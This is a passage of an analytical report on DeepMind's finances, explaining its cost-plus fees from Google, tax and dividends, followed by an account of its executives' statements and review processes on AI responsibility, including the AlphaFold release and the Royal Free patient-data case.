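A company paid this way makes a profit however much it spends, as long as its customers accept the costs. At a margin of 7%, it makes an operating profit of £35 million if it spends £500 million, and £140 million if it spends £2 billion. A failed experiment adds as much to the fee as a successful one that costs the same. DeepMind could therefore spend as much as Google would agree to, and its profit does not show whether the executives spent the money well.

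Cutting costs reduces DeepMind's turnover and profit. In 2022 staff costs fell by £375 million, from £969 million to £595 million. The directors mentioned lower stock-based compensation (pay in shares). Other costs rose by £131 million, so total expenses fell by £244 million. At the previous year's margin, this fall in expenses would have lowered turnover by £266 million. The slightly smaller margin accounts for the other £18 million of the fall in turnover. Profit fell by £42 million, whereas an ordinary business that cut its costs this much would expect a higher profit.

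Much of the money also circulated within Alphabet. The Alphabet companies that employed the staff charged DeepMind Technologies Limited £594.5 million for them in 2022. DeepMind added this to its other costs, applied the margin and charged the total back to the group. Alphabet's consolidated accounts leave out such internal sales, so DeepMind's profit added nothing to the profit Alphabet reported to shareholders.

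The margin matters for tax. UK rules generally require related companies to charge each other what independent businesses would, and an independent research contractor would expect to make a profit. DeepMind's tax charge was £12.0 million for 2022 and £35.5 million for 2023, though just over half of the 2023 charge came from using up tax relief on old losses rather than from new tax due. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, reviewed the company's policy on these internal prices in both years.

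The percentages are overall ratios, not contract terms. The company does not publish its service agreements, and the margin may not apply equally to every cost. In the 2023 accounts the directors wrote only that DeepMind "incorporates a margin in the calculation of its service fees", without mentioning expenses. The ratio rose sharply in 2024, when turnover was £1,325 million on expenses of £1,114 million, or about 19% above cost, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year. Expenses fell by £277 million while profit rose from £113 million to £174 million, so the fee does not follow a single fixed percentage.

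### Was 2020 DeepMind's first real profit?

Much of the press treated the 2020 result as a commercial breakthrough. Analytics India Magazine (2021) called it "a significant milestone" and linked the higher revenue to DeepMind's growing success. It also overstated the turnaround by giving the previous year's loss as £649 million instead of $649 million.

Other writers were more suspicious. ITPro repeated a suggestion that "creative accounting" explained the rise in revenue, and TechTalks argued that DeepMind had become profitable only by tying itself to Google's business.

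The figures strongly favour pricing within the group as the explanation. Here is how much of the company's expenses its turnover covered.

| Year | Turnover as a share of expenses |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 25% |
| 2017 | 16% |
| 2019 | 37% |
| 2020 | 106% |
| 2021 | 109% |
| 2022 | 107% |
| 2023 | 110% |

DeepMind's income stayed just above its costs for four years, while those costs rose by £474 million, fell by £244 million and rose again by £381 million. A cost-plus fee would produce this pattern, but income from selling more successful technology would not be expected to follow costs so closely. The 2022 note does not prove that the same arrangement began in 2020, but the jump in income that year and the steady ratio of income to costs afterwards make it very likely.

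Alphabet's spending on the research changed much less than DeepMind's reported profit or loss. DeepMind's expenses rose by only £63 million, or 9%, in 2020, while its turnover rose by £561 million. Alphabet funded the laboratory mostly through loans in 2019 and through fees in 2020.

"Creative accounting" is still too harsh, because groups commonly pay their research companies this way and the directors described the margin openly in the 2022 accounts. The profit was real for DeepMind Technologies Limited as a legal entity, which owed tax on it, but it wasn't evidence that the laboratory could support itself. TechTalks was right that DeepMind depended on Google, but this wasn't new. Quartz had found that all of DeepMind's 2016 revenue came from other Alphabet companies.

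Google may well have gained far more from DeepMind than it paid. Savings from better cooling and any extra sales from better speech technology would appear in other companies' accounts, mixed with everything else that affected their results. DeepMind's fee measures what the research cost, so neither its earlier losses nor its later profits show whether Google got good value.

### Pay, computers and staff elsewhere

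The accounts do not show what Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu, Ibrahim or Murdoch earned. Other group companies paid the statutory directors, who did not run the laboratory. DeepMind also used an exemption that allows a subsidiary to leave out the pay of its key managers.

The accounts also do not show the full cost of the laboratory's computing. At the end of 2022 the company's own IT equipment had a book value of £1,000, so its researchers must have trained their models on machines that belonged to other parts of Google. The £415 million of expenses other than staff costs may include a charge for this, but the company does not break that amount down. Even an itemised charge would show only the price set within the group, which could differ from what the computing cost Google.

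DeepMind Technologies Limited had no branches outside the UK, although the laboratory had researchers abroad. Its accounts may include some of the spending on them, through charges from other companies, but the rest would have been recorded elsewhere in Alphabet. The merger with Google Brain also makes comparisons harder. Turnover rose by 41% in 2023, but this can't be read as the cost of absorbing Brain, because the directors wrote that the merger had "no impact on the operations of the company".

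### The dividend and Google's promise of support

In 2023 DeepMind paid a dividend of £175 million to its parent, DeepMind Holdings. This was £62 million more than its profit that year, and more than half of its total profits since 2020. DeepMind still had an accumulated deficit of several hundred million pounds, so it could presumably pay the dividend only because the waived loans counted towards its reserves. The dividend returned to the group some of the money Google had paid DeepMind in fees. The company paid no dividend for 2021, 2022 or 2024.

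DeepMind took part in a cash pool, in which Alphabet's subsidiaries place spare money with one company in the group, so its profits did not give its managers an independent fund for research. At the end of 2023, DeepMind had no separate cash balance, but other group companies owed it £332 million, including its money in the pool.

Google LLC, the American company through which Alphabet owns DeepMind, also promised in writing to give DeepMind "adequate financial support" for at least twelve months after the directors approved the 2022 accounts. Google renewed the promise for 2023 and 2024. Parent companies often write such letters, and the promise is not a sign that DeepMind was in trouble. The directors relied on it, even in profitable years, when they judged that DeepMind could keep paying its debts.

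## What the executives said and did about responsibility and safety

In 2022, the last full year before the merger, Ibrahim, Murdoch and Kavukcuoglu each signed an essay on DeepMind's responsibilities. Ibrahim was the most directly responsible for the subject, because she organised the group that reviewed the laboratory's research for possible harm. DeepMind published all three essays on its own website, so they are better evidence of its public position than of what happened inside the laboratory.

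### What they said before the merger

In the July 2025 Masters of Scale podcast episode *How Google DeepMind is building AI that can help humanity*, Ibrahim said she had planned to take a year off after Coursera. Her former boss John Doerr, who sat on Alphabet's board, persuaded her to meet one entrepreneur. She hesitated because she knew little about machine learning and the job was in London, while she lived in Silicon Valley. She decided after 50 hours of interviews. CNN's *Why the COO of one of the world's foremost AI companies spent* (2024) reports that she was also weighing the risks and benefits of working on AI at all. Both accounts rely on her memories six or seven years later. In her statement for Hassabis's April 2018 announcement, she expressed no doubts and praised DeepMind's "strong commitment to ethics and values".

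Ibrahim (2022) wrote in *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly* that she joined DeepMind largely because its founders and staff cared as much as she did about helping society. She traced her interest to 2000, when she spent two months setting up a computer room at the Lebanese orphanage where her father grew up. She realised there that many of the products she was building at Intel were out of reach for millions of people. Her examples of harm from AI were everyday ones, such as systems that amplify human bias in hiring and policing.

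Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, wanted AI companies to consult widely. She wrote in an essay that DeepMind sometimes consulted experts in security, privacy, bioethics or psychology, and sometimes the people its technology would directly affect. These outsiders only advised DeepMind, which still made the decisions. In the Salesforce podcast *How to Make AI Inclusive with DeepMind COO Lila Ibrahim*, she applied the same idea to hiring, so that the people building AI would represent the world they were changing.

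Ibrahim also recommended *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continuous small improvements. Her example was Coursera, which replaced strict course deadlines with self-paced study. Enrolment rose but fewer students finished, so the company added suggested weekly goals.

In September 2022, Murdoch wrote about safety from the commercial side in an essay mostly about products. He described keeping the work "safe, ethical, and inclusive at every stage" as one of the greatest challenges of his field, and argued that AI was too important to "move fast and break things". He gave no example of a product that DeepMind had delayed, changed or turned down for safety reasons. He mentioned the data-centre cooling system but didn't describe its safety limits, which would have helped his case.

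Five days later DeepMind published *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, in which Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) wrote that every new technology can do harm and that DeepMind would not "get it right every time". Kavukcuoglu is the first of the five authors and Ibrahim is the third, so the essay is better evidence of the laboratory's position than of Kavukcuoglu's own views.

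### The principles and the review committee

DeepMind's Operating Principles contained six commitments: social benefit, scientific excellence and integrity, safety and ethics, accountability to people, responsible sharing of knowledge, and diversity, equity and inclusion. They also ruled out four kinds of work: weapons, surveillance technologies, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that DeepMind's principles had guided it since its founding, but the exclusions closely follow a list in the AI Principles that Google published in June 2018, so their wording probably dates from 2018 or later.

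The Institutional Review Committee (IRC) met every two weeks to apply these principles to individual projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, safety and security experts, engineers and policy staff. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not name the members.

The IRC probably grew out of a group that already existed when Ibrahim arrived. She wrote that one of her first initiatives was to formalise a "multidisciplinary leadership group" to advise on the risks of research. She gave it no name or specific objective until it had met several times, because she wanted people to talk candidly first. She did not call it the IRC, but her description closely matches those of the IRC. On Constellation Research's site, she also wrote that she oversaw the groups that assessed the effects of DeepMind's work.

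It is less clear whether the committee could stop a project. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that its members suggested research "to change or slow" and identified projects that needed outside advice. Ibrahim wrote only that her group "advises". Neither essay mentions a veto or a project that the committee blocked. The committee may have had more power in practice, since a group of senior managers could presumably cancel work without a formal veto.

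After the merger, the review group took the name Responsibility and Safety Council. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023) still described an internal review committee in June 2023, while Belias's slides *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* used the new name in September 2024. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page calls the council "longstanding", so the existing group was probably just renamed. The page lists Ibrahim as co-chair with Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. But it still calls Ibrahim chief operating officer, a job she left in January 2026, so she may no longer be co-chair. A separate council under Legg deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks.

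The standard for reviewing projects also changed. The IRC worked from DeepMind's Operating Principles, but Ibrahim's council assesses the projects it advises on against "our AI Principles". This almost certainly means Google's principles, which Google could rewrite. In its June 2023 interview with Ibrahim, TNW gave autonomous weapons as an example of what DeepMind refused to pursue. In February 2025 Google deleted the list of excluded applications, which included weapons and surveillance, from its AI Principles.

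### The AlphaFold release

The AlphaFold release is the best-documented case that the IRC reviewed. In 2020 DeepMind was preparing for CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experiments have only recently revealed. Its researchers realised that AlphaFold might solve the problem of predicting protein structures. DeepMind had to decide what to publish and in what form, and it consulted more than 30 specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields.

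One worry DeepMind discussed with specialists was that somebody might use AlphaFold to do harm, since many toxins are proteins. DeepMind concluded that AlphaFold would not make this meaningfully easier, because anyone attempting it would still face many practical obstacles. Future systems would need their own assessment. Many of the specialists argued strongly for free access, because AlphaFold was useful in so many areas of science.

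Another danger was that biologists would rely on wrong predictions. AlphaFold gives each part of a structure a confidence score, and DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions. The specialists persuaded it to keep them and label them clearly. The low scores turned out to be useful because they often indicate that a protein has no fixed shape, according to TNW.

The specialists also warned that the release could widen the gap between well-funded and poorly funded fields of research. They urged DeepMind to give practical help to scientists studying diseases that mainly affect poorer countries, because these diseases often attract little funding.

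The IRC endorsed a package of releases. In July 2021 DeepMind published the AlphaFold paper and its source code. A week later it opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. Hassabis announced the database in *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands*, which DeepMind's site now dates to 2022. The database started with predictions for every protein in the human body and grew within about a year to more than 200 million structures, nearly all the proteins known to science. DeepMind also partnered with researchers working on Chagas disease, leishmaniasis and plastic-eating enzymes. Ibrahim said in the 2025 podcast that DeepMind later noticed low use of the database in Africa and helped train researchers there who could teach others.

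The consultation changed what DeepMind released. But the committee did not have to choose between safety and the laboratory's ambitions, because the specialists saw little danger in publishing and DeepMind's scientists had good reason to want their work widely used. The decision had some commercial cost, since competitors of Isomorphic Labs, which launched that same year, could use the predictions for free. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues were describing their own employer's decision, and they did not name the specialists or report any objections to publication. They wrote that DeepMind knew of no misuse as of September 2022.

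### The ethics board, patient data and independence

DeepMind's earlier record on oversight was much weaker. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the laboratory, according to sources who spoke to The Information. DeepMind had consistently refused to say who was on it, according to reports in The Guardian cited in TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit*. In October 2017 DeepMind launched a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, which it hoped would "challenge assumptions – including our own". The Verge's report on the launch, reposted as *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017), noted that the unit would work in parallel with DeepMind's product staff and that the board remained a mystery.

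The sale reportedly also came with a ban on military uses. Huxiu's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026), a Chinese article about the DeepMind ethicist Iason Gabriel, states that Google broke this condition by agreeing to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The 2014 contract is not public, so it is hard to know how firmly it bound Google.

The most serious failure involved hospital records. In 2015 DeepMind began working with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three hospitals, on an app to alert clinicians to acute kidney injury. The trust gave it data on 1.6 million patients. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the law, partly by failing to tell patients properly how it was using their records. The Verge blamed DeepMind for not informing patients, but the regulator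 held the trust responsible because it had supplied the data (IoT World Today, *AI Summit 2022*, 2022). DeepMind avoided a sanction but admitted that it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS" and the rules on patient data.

Murdoch was less direct when asked about the lessons of the case at a conference in 2022. He said DeepMind needed to review projects step by step and get "the right eyes on the work", and he pointed to the outside experts it had consulted on AlphaFold. That was a real improvement in procedure, but AlphaFold did not use patient records, so his example had little to do with consent or medical privacy.

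DeepMind's health team had one unusually open form of oversight. When DeepMind Health launched in February 2016, more than a year before the ruling, it announced an Independent Review Panel, which published annual reports naming its members. DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) lists nine members, including Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet. DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) lists eight.

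Ibrahim arrived in April 2018, so the promise of an ethics board, the Royal Free project and the ruling all predate her. Kavukcuoglu was at DeepMind throughout, and Murdoch joined in the year the project began, although Suleyman ran the health work.

In November 2018, seven months after Ibrahim joined, DeepMind announced that the team behind the hospital app would move to Google. The health team's independent review panel closed. Critics objected that DeepMind had promised never to connect patient data to Google accounts or services. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data, and that a panel for a British health business was unlikely to suit a global one. The hospitals' control of the data was a reasonable answer on privacy. The move to a global business might have been a reason to change the panel, but not to leave the health team without independent reviewers.

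The last dispute was over control of DeepMind itself. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the laboratory had spent years seeking more legal independence from Google and had considered a structure like a non-profit's. The founders thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused, and Hassabis told staff that spring that the talks were over. DeepMind responded by praising its partnership with Google and the research Google's support had made possible. Google had paid for nearly all of that research, and the founders, who had also left the legal board, had little to bargain with.

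### The change of mission

In the accounts for 2022, DeepMind's directors wrote that the company's mission was to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". In the accounts for 2023, the mission was to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives".

The new mission could be a firmer commitment because, unlike the old one, it contains wording about how DeepMind should go about its work. Ibrahim quoted a shorter version of the new mission in the 2025 podcast and said that her job let her help shape how DeepMind carried it out.

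The other explanation is that the new wording came with the merger. DeepMind's directors reported the merger on the same page, and at the same time changed their description of the business from "research and application of cutting edge machine learning" to "AI systems development". The mission no longer mentioned science, and its promise to improve billions of lives resembles Murdoch's 2022 essay about putting research into Google's products. In Business Insider's *Lila Ibrahim helps run Google's AI 'engine room'* (2024), Ibrahim described the merged laboratory as "the engine room of Google in the AI era".

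The merger is the better explanation. The directors' paragraph on risk management is the same in both years, and neither set of accounts lists harm caused by AI among the company's main risks. DeepMind's executives were already using the slogan "pioneering responsibly" in 2022, so the idea of "responsibly" was not new. The bigger change was from advancing science to building products for Google's users.

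### What they have said since the merger

In May 2023 Ibrahim signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which said the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. Press reports name Ibrahim but not Kavukcuoglu or Murdoch, who may still have been among the more than 350 signatories.

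Ibrahim still defends that decision. Royle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* that she called the chance of extinction "not zero" and declined to be more exact because it would be "just me guessing". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance at 10% to 20% within three decades. Ibrahim said it would be irresponsible for AI companies not to discuss the danger, and recalled that technology investors had not talked enough about the risks of earlier products.

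Her 2022 essay concentrated on bias and unequal access. By July 2025 she was describing a wider range of risks, including bias, misinformation, deliberate misuse, and the question of who would control advanced AI and whose values it would follow. She said that an internal group reviewed all of Google DeepMind's models, and that the laboratory had published a report on the ethics of AI assistants when it first demonstrated Astra, its prototype assistant.

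She also still recommended *kaizen*, and said that when problems arose, what mattered was how quickly the company could respond and learn. This approach works for a badly designed online course, and often for a biased model, because the developer can correct the mistake. It doesn't protect against a disaster that leaves nobody to correct it. Her advice that developers consider safety from the start of training suits extreme risks better.

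Lila Ibrahim's views on who should take part in developing AI have hardly changed. In TIME's *Lila Ibrahim* (2026), she said AI companies should build the technology "for and with communities, so it doesn't just happen to them". Her new job as chief AI readiness officer includes working with governments' AI safety institutes, and she expects every AI company to eventually have someone in that role.

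Kavukcuoglu has said less in public about safety. In *Building AI that benefits humanity* (Mai, 2024), he says of the spread of AI into products, "Sometimes, maybe it's too fast." He compared AI to aircraft and bridges, which engineers design to be safe from the beginning. The comparison is a good argument for starting early, but engineers can calculate the load on a bridge far more reliably than anyone can predict how a large AI model will behave. He also said that Google DeepMind wanted general technology that would act as a "multiplier to human intelligence", not systems for one field. Mai is a marketing manager at Google Cloud and the remarks come from a sponsored podcast, so Kavukcuoglu was unlikely to be pressed on what he would do about the speed.

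When Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis in August 2026, he wrote in a post that Google DeepMind would "double down" on its Gemini models, frontier research and products (reproduced in Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, 2026). A short post about a new job is weak evidence of how he weighs speed against safety. He now has far more control over both than he did in 2024.
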